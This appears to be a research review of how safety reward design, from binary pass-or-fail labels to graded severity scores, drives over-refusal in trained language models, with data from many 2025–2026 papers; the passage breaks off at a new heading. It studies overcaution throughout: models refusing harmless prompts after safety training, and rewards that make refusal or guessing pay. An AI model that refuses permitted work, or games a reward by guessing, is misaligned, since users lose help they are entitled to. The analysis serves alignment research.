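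The hybrid reward added a graded helpfulness score and an explicit penalty for refusing at the same time, so it's hard to say which made the difference. The safety threshold may also have changed, because the hybrid formula penalises "unsafe" answers and the team doesn't specify whether "controversial" ones count. The refusal penalty also applied to harmful requests, so the model was learning to handle those without a standard refusal, which is a different skill from helping someone with a harmless question. The hybrid also made the model somewhat less safe than guard-only training did. Qwen3-235B classified 13.5% of the hybrid model's answers as unsafe, against 0.3% after guard-only training, while WildGuard classified 1.9% of the hybrid model's answers as unsafe.

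### Two binary labels, or one graded score

If the guard-only reward went wrong because it had no term for usefulness, then adding one should help even if it is just as coarse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran something close to that test in *The Alignment Waltz*. Their main method trains a second model to give feedback, but one baseline trains a single Llama-3.1-8B model with a reward of 1 if the answer is neither unsafe nor an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. A judge model supplied both labels. The prompts combined attacks from WildJailbreak with borderline harmless requests from OR-Bench. The reward had no separate helpfulness score.

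The purely binary reward reduced over-refusal while making the model safer. Unsafe answers fell from 26.5% to 12.2% on average across three attack benchmarks, and refusals of benign prompts fell from 25.7% to 8.6% on average across two benchmarks. Almost all of the drop in refusals was on a hard subset of OR-Bench (45.3% to 11.9%), whose prompts resemble the training prompts. On FORTRESS, a benchmark the model hadn't trained on, refusals fell only slightly, from 6.0% to 5.2%.

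Unlike the guard-only run, the baseline both labels over-refusals and includes harmless prompts, on which a refusal can be a mistake. The prompt mix alone affects how often models refuse. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, a 2025 paper on a method called TARS, varied the share of harmful training prompts from 10% to 90%. A larger share made the models safer, but they also refused more and reasoned more briefly. The Qwen3Guard runs fall outside that range because they used only harmful prompts. *AlphaAlign* (2025) labels responses even more crudely, by searching for stock refusal phrases, but avoids rewarding blanket refusal by giving zero reward for refusing a benign prompt.

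A graded safety reward can also cause over-refusal when it is the only reward. In one experiment in *Don't Walk the Line* (2025), the reward was the distance between a guard model's score and 0.5, so a model got more reward the clearer the guard's verdict was, whether safe or unsafe. The smallest model ended up refusing nearly everything, while the larger ones became more helpful on benign prompts. The paper suggests that the smallest model lacked the capacity to optimise the reward.

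*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) used a safety judge's probability directly as the reward for GRPO. On Llama, all 15 checkpoints trained this way lost to the untrained model on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of ordinary instructions. Adding a helpfulness term on benign and general prompts raised the win rates to 0.594 and 0.532, though a Qwen model stayed below its starting point. AlpacaEval measures answer quality, so these losses may not be refusals. Converting the judge's probability into a pass-or-fail verdict weakened the protection against attacks. If coarse labels drove models towards blanket refusal, we would expect stronger protection.

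*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) likewise starts from continuous scores and still treats over-refusal as a risk. It attributes this risk to applying one safety objective to all prompts, and gives harmful and benign prompts different rewards.

Two correct binary labels do seem to be too little feedback in one case, when a model has to correct an over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues turned the correct labels for an answer into a stock sentence (roughly, "avoid over-refusal") and had the untrained model revise its answer. Refusals of benign prompts fell from 25.7% to 16.6%. They fell further, to 12.7%, when a second untrained model wrote its own feedback instead, without access to the correct labels. The researchers' explanation is that a model needs to be given a reason before it will follow an instruction to answer a prompt that looks risky. The stock sentence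 did better on unsafe answers (7.0% against 13.4%), where the instruction is only to be more careful.

### Refusal spreads between similar prompts

A rival explanation is that models trained to refuse one prompt also refuse similar ones, even if every training label is correct. The reward format would then hardly matter. Lu and colleagues proposed this explanation for their fine-tuning experiment, which produced over-refusal without any reward.

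Their measure of similarity, K, compares the model's gradients for two prompts. They computed it only for the first token of the answer, because the opening largely determines whether the model refuses, and used 25 toxic prompts, 25 toxic-looking prompts and 25 ordinary ones. Refusals also spread to ordinary prompts. The probability of refusing a request to describe how a hurricane forms rose to about 10% in the early and middle stages of training.

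If this account is right, lowering K before safety training should reduce over-refusal without any change to the safety data. Lu and colleagues tested this with a method called contrastive refinement. They first trained the model to separate its internal activations for 500 toxic prompts from those for 250 prompts that only looked toxic, then fine-tuned it on refusals as usual. The table also includes a version that skips the first step and instead adds the toxic-looking prompts to the fine-tuning data. Compliance is the percentage of harmless OR-Bench prompts that the model answered, and safety is the percentage of toxic prompts that received a safe response.

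| Model | Standard: compliance / safety | Extra prompts: compliance / safety | Contrastive: compliance / safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72 / 72 | 69 / 77 | 83 / 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 / 95 | 53 / 95 | 71 / 94 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59 / 93 | 59 / 91 | 85 / 91 |

The standard and contrastive runs used the same refusals for the same toxic prompts, yet compliance differed by 11 to 37 points, so the format of the safety label can't account for the difference. Contrastive training also lowered Llama's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science quiz, from 45% to 39%, and a judge preferred its general answers to the standard model's only 46% of the time. The method requires someone to sort the prompts into toxic and toxic-looking, but this adds another two-way label for prompts, not a finer scale for answers.

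### Harmless words from harmful prompts

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call the innocent part of a harmful request a refusal trigger. In a request for help with a fake testimonial video, for example, the trigger includes making a video and asking for help. To extract triggers, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts with the harm removed, so that breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became retrieving documents from it legally.

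They then tested a version of Llama-3 with its safety training removed. It initially refused 3.6% of the triggers. After fine-tuning on harmful prompts alone, it refused all of them, and with 80% of the training weight on ordinary instructions, it still refused 71.4%. Loose paraphrases that dropped details of the original lowered this to 45.4%. The model refused less often as the wording moved away from the training prompts, as the similarity account predicts.

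Their reinforcement learning runs bear most directly on rewards. The rule-based reward was the same in both, and only the benign training prompts changed. One run used Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and the other used prompts made from the triggers. Results in percent:

| Training | Refused, OR-Bench (hard) | Refused, JailbreakBench (benign) | Attacks succeeded, SorryBench | Attacks succeeded, HEx-PHI |
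|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8 | 10 | 85.7 | 84.6 |
| Alpaca prompts | 98.5 | 67 | 8.2 | 0.3 |
| Trigger prompts | 57.1 | 18 | 25.3 | 9.7 |

Changing the benign data cut refusals on OR-Bench by 41 points under an identical reward. Some of that drop reflects the old tradeoff between safety and over-refusal, because attacks also succeeded more often. It is hard to tell how much because, as noted at the start of this section, the measurement looks for refusal phrases and counts any other reply to a harmful prompt as a successful attack, even if the reply is careful and safe. Matching the data to the triggers helped, but the refusal rate was still 57.1%, far above its starting level.

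Training by imitation caused broader over-refusal than training with a coarse reward, at least in this one model. After learning to imitate refusals, with Alpaca as the benign data, the model refused 95.8% of grade-school mathematics problems. When the same starting model was trained with the rule-based reward, it refused none of them. Under both methods, it refused nearly all hard OR-Bench prompts (99.9% with imitation and 98.5% with the reward).

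### Same label, different wording

The same "refuse" label can come with many different target answers. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) kept the prompts and labels fixed and changed only the text of the refusals. For each of 256 harmful prompts, they prepared several versions of the response: a stock apology followed by an explanation, the apology alone, or the explanation alone. They mixed these with 1,024 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned models that had no earlier chat training.

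When trained with both the apology and the explanation, Llama-3.1-8B answered 40% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. It answered 46% with only the apology and 65% with only the explanation. Asked how to blow up a balloon, one of these Llama models explained how, while another apologised and declined to describe anything that might cause damage. For Mistral-7B, removing the apology raised the share of these prompts it answered from 52% to 76%.

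Just moving the apology from the start of the response to the end raised Llama's compliance from 40% to 56%. Explanations that named the requested act worked better than generic ones (75% against 63%), presumably because they tie the refusal to what is wrong with the request. The loss of safety was small, with compliance on harmful prompts staying at 2% on one benchmark and rising from 2% to 6% on another. So changing the wording without changing any label can shift over-refusal by 25 points. This training was again by imitation, and training with a reward model or guard would not give the policy a stock apology to copy. But a policy that already has the habit will bring it into reinforcement learning.

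### Can correct labels stop the spread?

So far the harmless look-alikes were mostly missing from the safety training, which leaves an easy reply: label some of them correctly and the problem should go away. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, studied that case. For a harmless look-alike, let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of a helpful answer. A training step on harmful prompts changes it by approximately

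η × (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harm

where η is the learning rate, g_harm is the combined gradient from the harmful prompts, and the other two are the gradients the look-alike would produce if its target were a refusal or a helpful answer. The dot measures how far two gradients point the same way. If g_harm lines up better with g_refuse than with g_help, every step on harmful prompts makes refusing the look-alike relatively more likely, whatever its own label.

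In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients from different harmful prompts were similar and concentrated in a few directions because refusals are repetitive. Gradients from ordinary prompts and from harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones were more scattered and partly cancelled out. The model's internal representations seemed to follow a similar pattern. Harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes were visibly separate at layer 13 of 32 but overlapped more in later layers.

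Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on 500 examples: 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary ones, and 100 look-alikes with helpful answers. Their own method, GOAL, uses the same examples. It removes from each look-alike's gradient the part that lies along the main refusal directions, and adds a contrastive step like the one in Lu and colleagues' work. The percentage of hard OR-Bench prompts that each model answered was:

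| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 62.3 | 58.1 | 70.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 26.5 | 66.0 | 77.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 20.0 | 59.0 | 73.0 |

Gemma's results support the argument best, because its compliance fell slightly even though the training data contained correctly labelled look-alikes. On XSTest, however, its compliance rose from 69.8% to 80.9%. For the two Llama models, a hundred correct examples accounted for most of the gain, adding about 39 points each, and GOAL added another 11 points for one and 14 for the other. Safety scores hardly differed between the two kinds of training. The test prompts came from some of the same collections as the training prompts, and all three models date from 2023 or early 2024, when over-refusal was much worse.

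GOAL's success is also only indirect evidence for the formula. According to the formula, gradients from harmful prompts cause over-refusal. GOAL leaves those gradients unchanged to avoid weakening safety, and edits the gradients from the look-alikes instead.

### When safety is learned first

Saturation offers another route from rewards to over-refusal. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, ran into it with a model that reasons before answering. They wanted the model to explore harmful readings of a request in its reasoning and then give a safe answer, so that it would refuse only after considering what the request might mean. On harmful prompts they rewarded

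min(harmfulness of the reasoning, 0.3) + (1 − harmfulness of the answer)

with both harmfulness scores on a continuous scale from an automatic moderation system. Harmless prompts had a separate helpfulness reward. The algorithm was GRPO with eight answers per prompt, and the sum applied to the whole text, reasoning and answer alike.

Answer safety reached its maximum early, but the reasoning kept becoming more harmful, well past what was useful. This harmfulness spread to the reasoning on harmless prompts, where helpfulness fell. Kim and Kumar conclude that this imbalance made over-refusal worse. When they skipped the answers that already had the maximum safety score, the reasoning became less harmful instead, because safe answers and safe reasoning occurred together in this model.

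The safety score here was continuous and still saturated, so this result is not about pass-or-fail labels. The remaining objective was harmful reasoning, whereas in the usual setup it would be helpfulness. Once every answer in a group is safe, a helpfulness score applied to the same prompts favours useful answers over bare refusals. When a safety label saturates and a helpfulness score remains, refusals should therefore fall late in training, unless the policy by then produces only refusals.

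Kim and Kumar fixed the problem with labels that were finer in a different sense, with each score covering less text. They rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately, normalised the two rewards separately, and updated the model only where the answer's advantage wasn't zero. On a combined measure of resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts, where 1 is perfect, the resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930, compared with 0.910 for the version with one summed reward and 0.892 for training on answer safety alone. All three used the same reward models, data and starting model. The differences are small, and each score comes from a single model made by averaging the weights of four runs. The summed reward also scored higher than answer safety alone, even though it supposedly made over-refusal worse. The training curves tracked helpfulness scores, not refusals, so the link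 to over-refusal is partly an inference.

### How much can the label format explain?

Scoring safety on two levels instead of many probably causes only a small part of over-refusal. Over-refusal shifted by tens of points when researchers changed the benign prompts, the wording of refusals or the model's internal representations without changing the safety labels. It decreased with a reward made entirely of binary verdicts, and graded safety rewards did not reliably prevent it. The reward's omission of usefulness explains the Qwen3Guard refusals better than its lack of gradations does.

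A two-level reward could still cause over-refusal when answers fall near the boundary between safe and unsafe. In the invented group at the start, a careful answer passed 90% of the time, and in 66% of groups nothing failed. If the guard model is strict about a topic and passes only half of the careful answers, that share drops to 6%, and nearly every group trains the model to treat refusing as safer. A strict guard model is most likely to fail careful answers to dual-use requests. The guard-only reward was strict in this way because it failed everything "controversial", but the Qwen team didn't run it with a more lenient threshold.

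## What changes when harm is graded by severity?

A severity grade can push a model from a dangerous answer towards a milder one, even when both would fail under a pass-or-fail label and so earn the same reward. It might also reduce over-refusal, because a careful answer near the boundary would lose only part of its reward.

The best-known attempt to grade harm by severity is OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. It produced more helpful answers and less severe failures, but OpenAI changed several other things along with the grading. In the cleanest experiment, which varied only how finely safety was scored, the finer score reduced harm and had no consistent effect on over-refusal.

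### How safe-completion training works

Earlier OpenAI models learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. OpenAI illustrates the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. One reads like an engineering exercise, and the other opens by asking how to light the charge. o3, an older reasoning model, answered the first in full and refused the second.

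The new training has two stages. In the first, OpenAI gives a reasoning model the prompt together with the relevant safety policy and asks it to choose one of three response modes:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- a safe completion, meaning high-level guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the content but doesn't forbid it outright
- a refusal with redirection, which briefly explains the refusal and offers alternatives, if even a partial answer would be unsafe

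A judge model filters out unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to imitate the remaining reasoning and answers from the prompt, without the policy text.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with two reward models, which see the prompt and the final answer but not the reasoning. The safety score s is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline or minor violations. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1, and an answer can earn it in two ways. Direct helpfulness means doing what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness means serving the user's broader interests, for example with a well-explained refusal and a safe alternative. The reward is

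r = h × s

A severe violation therefore earns nothing, however helpful it is, and a safe but useless answer earns very little.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The criterion used to be whether the prompt was a request for advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and is now whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm. If someone asks about the most effective strategies of car thieves, the model can now give a broad overview of well-known methods. It should still refuse if the user states a clear intent to cause harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

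### The firework answers under this reward

The table applies the product to the four invented answers to the firework question, with the same three safety labels as before.

| Answer | h | s | Graded safety | B fails | B passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full and unsafe | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: detailed, minor lapse | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.80 |
| C: safe partial answer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
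| D: bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The lenient label ranks B first despite its lapse. Graded safety ranks C first by a narrow margin, and the strict binary label does so by a wider one. The strict label therefore ranks the right answer first as long as the model can write one like C, but it gives the model no reason to prefer B to A.

The grading matters much more if the model can't yet write C. As with the sum, the graded score favours B, while the strict label favours the bare refusal. The refusal's reward is just 0.10, but GRPO divides by the group's spread, so the refusal's advantage is +1.41, the same as an excellent answer with a reward of 1.0 would get in its place.

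The graded result also depends on B's exact safety score. If the safety model gave B 0.8 instead of 0.7, B's reward would be 0.64 and it would beat C. The two answers would tie at 0.75, because B is a third more helpful than C. A reward like this needs cardinal information, meaning how large the differences between answers are. With only ordinal information, meaning the order of the answers, we would know that C is safer than B but not which should win.

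### The controlled comparison

To test the method, OpenAI trained two models with a setup similar to the one used for its small reasoning model o4-mini. The models differed only in their safety training, with one learning refusals and the other safe completions. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, four times per prompt. A reasoning model labelled every answer safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

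The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. Its helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. That last gain is less surprising given the rating scale, which gives a bare refusal 1, a refusal with safety advice 2, and one with concrete alternatives 3. OpenAI had trained the model to write the higher-scoring kinds. The model was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with illicit acts, though OpenAI thinks the extra failures were probably mild.

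OpenAI then had human reviewers compare the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each comparison without seeing the company's policy. They rated safety from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), with 2 and 3 counting as safe. By this measure, 90% of the safe-completion model's answers were safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. They also tended to prefer the safe-completion model when asked which answer better balanced helpfulness and harm.

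The average safety ratings were 2.57 and 2.51, a statistically significant but small difference. The distribution is more informative. The share of answers that reviewers rated 0 fell by a third, while the share rated 0 or 1 fell by roughly a quarter, from 13% to 10%. Serious failures therefore fell by a somewhat larger proportion than failures in general, as one would expect if training penalised them more.

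OpenAI also had a model grade how harmful each unsafe answer was, considering how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were less harmful than the other model's for benign, dual-use and malicious prompts.

On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers than o3, so its overall rate of serious failures was proportionally even lower. But the two models differ in architecture, training data and general ability, any of which could have contributed. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training left safety on these prompts unchanged and raised helpfulness by about half a point.

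### What else OpenAI changed

The controlled models shared everything but their safety training, so the safety training must have caused the differences between them. That training introduced intermediate safety scores, but it also based safety judgments on the answer instead of the prompt, rewarded refusals for being useful, and taught the model a separate mode for partial answers.

The greater helpfulness could occur without graded safety labels, because a model rewarded for useful refusals will write more of them even if every safety label is binary.

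Milder failures are better evidence that grading has an effect, since a strict binary label treats all failures alike. But the partial-answer mode could produce the same pattern, because a partial answer that mistakenly includes some operational detail will usually reveal less than full compliance. OpenAI's summary of the research attributes the extra caution to dropping the binary choice between complying and refusing. Isolating the effect of grading would require repeating the training with s rounded to 0 or 1 and everything else unchanged, which OpenAI does not report doing.

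### Learning severity from stricter and looser rules

A reward model can also learn about severity without anyone rating it on a scale. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande et al., 2026) describes the Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM), which takes a written set of safety rules along with the conversation and estimates the probability that the latest answer is safe under those rules. A game studio, for example, might allow fights but not severed limbs.

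They generated the training data in four steps:

1. A language model lists common kinds of violation within a category, such as violence, and ranks them by severity.
2. A language model writes a series of guidelines. The loosest bans only the most severe kind, the next bans the two most severe, and so on.
3. A safety classifier applies the guidelines to real conversations. The researchers keep a pair of guidelines only if they can be 95% confident that the stricter one flags more than 95% of what the looser one flags.
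4. The reward model sees the same conversation under both guidelines and learns to give it a lower safety score under the stricter one.

The loss for the last step is

loss = −log σ(L_loose − L_strict)

where L is the log-odds that the answer is safe and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would teach the wrong ranking and is presumably a slip.)

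The third step was necessary because the language model often failed to write the guidelines as instructed, and loosening them didn't steadily reduce the number of violations caught. Even after filtering, two of the researchers who checked 100 pairs by hand agreed with the intended order only 85% of the time.

A severe violation is unsafe even under loose guidelines, while a mild one is unsafe only under strict ones, so the model learns roughly how far an answer is from the line between safe and unsafe. The guideline pairs contain only ordinal information, and attempts to extract more from them failed. Training a smaller Qwen model to keep a minimum gap between the two scores raised its calibration error (the difference between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) from 0.067 to 0.145 on one test set.

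The full model also trained on a second kind of generated data, which added or removed whole categories of rules. The table shows the results without that data, and then without the ordered guidelines as well. Ranking accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the model identified the safer case, so guessing would give 50%.

| Training data | Calibration error: BeaverTails | CoSApien | WildGuardMix | Ranking accuracy: BeaverTails pairs | Safe-RLHF | WildGuardMix pairs |
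|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 0.017 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 78.2 | 76.3 | 64.8 |
| Ordered guidelines only | 0.049 | 0.123 | 0.033 | 76.2 | 76.6 | 65.7 |
| Neither | 0.056 | 0.141 | 0.057 | 58.3 | 66.1 | 57.4 |

Removing the ordered guidelines lowered ranking accuracy by between 8 and 18 points. Two of the three ranking tests used pairs produced by the same procedure as the training data, which makes them easier for this model. But accuracy also fell by 10 points on the third, Safe-RLHF, which uses human comparisons. The effect on calibration was much smaller. Jiang and colleagues credit the ordered guidelines with most of the improvement in calibration, but on BeaverTails and CoSApien the other kind of data reduced calibration error more than the guidelines did.

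### From a better reward model to a better policy

The researchers then used CSRM to train Mistral-7B, an older and lightly safeguarded chat model, to follow five different sets of rules from the CoSApien benchmark. The reward was a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, as in OpenAI's work. For the safety score, they compared CSRM with Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, and with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general chat model acting as a judge.

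The table shows results with REINFORCE++, which resembles GRPO but normalises across the whole batch of prompts. Each cell gives safety (0 to 1), helpfulness (apparently on a five-point scale) and a combined score based on their product.

| Rules for | Llama Guard 3 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | CSRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab book publisher | 0.622 / 4.46 / 2.76 | 0.916 / 3.80 / 3.48 | 0.766 / 4.75 / 3.60 |
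| Film production | 0.778 / 4.28 / 3.39 | 0.866 / 3.49 / 3.11 | 0.810 / 4.93 / 3.98 |
| Game development | 0.709 / 4.48 / 3.13 | 0.869 / 3.59 / 3.10 | 0.797 / 4.72 / 3.71 |
| Language learning | 0.709 / 4.48 / 3.13 | 0.931 / 3.04 / 2.83 | 0.825 / 4.71 / 3.88 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.838 / 4.53 / 3.84 | 0.941 / 4.12 / 3.90 | 0.850 / 4.89 / 4.17 |

(The Llama Guard results for game development and language learning are identical, which is probably a copying error.)

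CSRM produced the best combined score in all five domains, but its safety scores were 0.06 to 0.15 lower than the Llama-3.1 judge's. For the Arab publisher, safety fell from 0.916 to 0.766. If the safety score is the share of safe answers, the unsafe share nearly tripled, from 8% to 23%. The combined score still rose because the answers were much more helpful.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the Llama-3.1 judge made the policy too cautious. This is plausible, since the judge also tended to label too much as unsafe in their classification tests. But a stricter judge would produce a safer, less helpful policy even if it were just as good at recognising severity. A developer who gave safety more weight than the combined score does could reasonably choose the Llama-3.1 policy.

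To separate quality from strictness, the researchers rescaled CSRM's log-odds to make safety count for more or less in the reward, and plotted the resulting tradeoffs. They did this only for the Arab publisher's rules. CSRM outperformed the other reward models across the whole range, so its advantage there didn't come only from leniency.

A second training method, reward distillation, trains the policy on pairs of answers generated in advance. Its results give some support for the other domains. CSRM again had the best combined score everywhere, and this time its safety was never more than 0.005 below the Llama-3.1 judge's. Most of the gains were smaller than with REINFORCE++.

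None of these comparisons isolates the effect of severity grading. The other two reward models also gave probabilities, and they differed from CSRM in their training and in how well they followed unfamiliar rules. For instance, the specific rules seemed to have little effect on policies trained with Llama Guard. The researchers didn't train any policies with the versions of CSRM from the ablation table, so it's unknown how much of the better tradeoff comes from the ordered guidelines.

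### Adding levels between safe and severe

A simpler approach is to add a few levels to the label. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, did this early on in a dataset of 265,000 question-and-answer pairs. People and AI models together sorted the unsafe pairs into three levels:

- Minor harm has short-term effects on individuals, who can recover without outside help.
- Moderate harm usually involves breaking the law. It can seriously hurt individuals or have a limited effect on groups, and it calls for government or professional intervention.
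- Severe harm is widespread and long-lasting, often affects whole groups, and requires a national or international response.

These levels describe the scale of the consequences, whereas OpenAI's safety score describes how badly an answer breaks the policy. One careless detail in an answer about explosives could be a minor violation that contributes to severe harm. A model trained on consequences alone might therefore get little reward for leaving out most of the dangerous detail.

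Ji and colleagues trained a moderation model on the severity levels but didn't use them in the reward when they trained chat models with reinforcement learning. The model that scored harm in that training learned from binary labels and from comparisons of which answer was more harmful. Its scores still tracked human ratings of severity well, so a reward model can learn to grade harm by severity from labels that have no intermediate levels.

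Minor harm was the hardest level to recognise. The moderation model's F1 score, which combines the share of cases it finds with the share of its alarms that are right, was 0.49 for minor harm, 0.81 for moderate harm and 0.67 for severe harm. Its F1 for distinguishing safe from unsafe was 0.93. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) shows a similar pattern for a grader that assigned prompts a severity from 0 to 3 in four categories of harm. In every category, the grader's F1 was lowest at level 1, where it ranged from 0.46 to 0.74. At level 3, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.99.

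This is a problem for severity grading because it differs most from a binary label on minor violations. In the firework example, suppose the grader overlooks the lapse in answer B one time in four and otherwise gives B a safety score of 0.7. B's average safety score rises to 0.775 and its average reward to 0.62, slightly above the 0.60 of the safe partial answer. A strict binary grader that missed the lapse equally often would give B an average reward of only 0.20.

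### The "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard has one intermediate level, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on which policy applies. The Qwen team found too few natural examples, so it constructed the label from disagreements between models. It split the training data in half and trained a strict and a lenient classifier on each half by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. The classifiers then labelled the half they hadn't seen, and the team assigned the "controversial" label where the strict and lenient verdicts conflicted. The label therefore marks answers whose verdict depends on how strict the classifier is, and these answers may or may not be moderately harmful.

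The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* directly tests the extra label, though only for the guard model. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter version with and without the label. Since the benchmarks have binary labels, the team scored the three-level version twice, counting "controversial" first as unsafe and then as safe. The F1 scores below are in percent, and the last row averages the report's seven benchmarks for answers.

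| Benchmark | Two labels | Three labels, controversial = unsafe | Three labels, controversial = safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (prompts) | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis (prompts) | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Average for answers | 82.2 | 83.1 | 81.1 |

The third label helped a lot on prompts because the benchmarks use different definitions of unsafe. ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation are permissive, Aegis is strict, and a model with a single fixed boundary can't suit all of them. The gains depend on choosing the better setting for each benchmark after seeing the results, but a company that knows its own policy could choose in advance.

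The differences on answers were only about one point in either direction. That matters for training because a reward usually depends on the answer. The team's reinforcement learning runs also didn't give the middle label its own value. A middle value of 0.5 would have given answer B in the firework example a reward of 0.40 under OpenAI's formula, which is below the reward for the safe partial answer but well above the reward for the fully unsafe one.

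### The same judge with a finer or coarser score

Experiments that compare coarse and fine safety labels usually change something else as well. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) compares guard models for images and text that learn from two or five levels of safety, but the two-level version discards all examples from the three middle levels, so the training data differs too. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains models to use software tools safely, one experiment replaced pairwise comparisons with a binary label for each attempt. The model then refused 79% of harmful tasks instead of 87%, and its score on harmless tasks also fell. However, this was a single training run, and it changed the form of the judgment rather than the number of levels.

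*Jev-as-a-Reward* has the cleanest comparison, between its probability reward and a pass-or-fail version. On harmful prompts, the probability reward was 1 minus the judge's probability of harm, and the pass-or-fail reward was 1 if that probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The judge, training method, prompts and other rewards were the same. Each version had two runs on Llama-3.1-8B, and the table gives both results in percent. HarmBench measures how often the model complies with harmful requests.

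| Reward on harmful prompts | HarmBench: harmful compliance | XSTest: over-refusal | OR-Bench (hard): over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (untrained model) | 28.7 | 8.0 | 28.7 |
| Probability | 4.0 and 15.3 | 6.0 and 7.2 | 25.6 and 15.7 |
| Pass or fail | 16.3 and 16.7 | 4.8 and 2.8 | 9.0 and 24.0 |

The finer probability reward had a small safety advantage at the end of the second run, but it was also ahead in tests at two earlier points in training.

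The results don't support the idea that pass-or-fail safety scoring by itself makes a model refuse too much. Both pass-or-fail runs refused fewer harmless XSTest prompts than either probability run. On OR-Bench, the direction of the difference changed from the first run to the second. With only two runs of each kind, a modest effect in either direction could easily be missed.

However, over-refusal had little chance to develop in this experiment. Only 40% of the training prompts were harmful. The rest were borderline or ordinary, and on those both versions received a graded reward for not refusing. Without that reward, a binary safety score might cause more over-refusal.

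The finer score probably helped by saturating less often. For harmful prompts, all eight answers in a group got the same reward 92% of the time with pass or fail, compared with 70–75% with the probability. Even 70% is high for a continuous score, which one might expect to vary in almost every group. Early in training, when the rewards in a group did differ, their SD was about 0.41 with pass or fail and 0.06 with the probability. GRPO scales both up to the same size, which could have amplified noise in the judge's small differences, but the model still became safer.

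The probability measures the judge's confidence that a response is harmful, not the severity of the harm. The judge might be 99% sure that a hateful joke is harmful and only 50% sure about a vague answer on explosives, even though the explosives answer could do far more damage. The reward would then penalise the joke more. The comparison shows that a finer score can improve safety, but it doesn't test a score based on severity. It also covers only a two-level score and a continuous one, so it doesn't show whether three or five levels would be enough.

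## What happens when "I don't know" gets its own label?

If a model gets no more reward for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, reinforcement learning trains it to guess. Giving abstention its own label, ranked between right and wrong, greatly reduces wrong answers but also loses some correct ones. The model can also abstain too often, declining questions it could have answered. These experiments test label granularity more cleanly than most safety experiments because some of them change only the reward for each outcome.

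Abstaining resembles refusing in that both avoid a bad answer by giving up a useful one, and both are easy to overdo because the same stock phrase fits any prompt. But a factual question usually has a reference answer, while people disagree about where "unsafe" begins. Whether to abstain also depends on whether the model can answer correctly, so a better model should abstain less. A request for help with a bombing should be refused however capable the model is. Pass-or-fail labels also count a refusal as safe but "I don't know" as incorrect.

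### When guessing pays

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer earns +1 and everything else earns −1, answering earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Abstaining earns −1, and an answer with probability p of being right earns 2p more than that on average. Answering is therefore never worse than abstaining, and even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making.

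If abstaining earns 0 instead, answering still earns 2p − 1 on average, so the model should answer only when p is above one half. A developer who considers errors worse than that can raise the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to λ, and the model should then answer only when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). For example, a penalty of 4 requires more than 80% confidence. This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow derived in 1970.

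A binary label could also group abstentions with correct answers and give both +1. Abstaining would then always earn at least as much as answering, so the reward would give the model no incentive to answer. The guard-only reward in the Qwen3Guard experiment treated refusals the same way.

### Two labels against three

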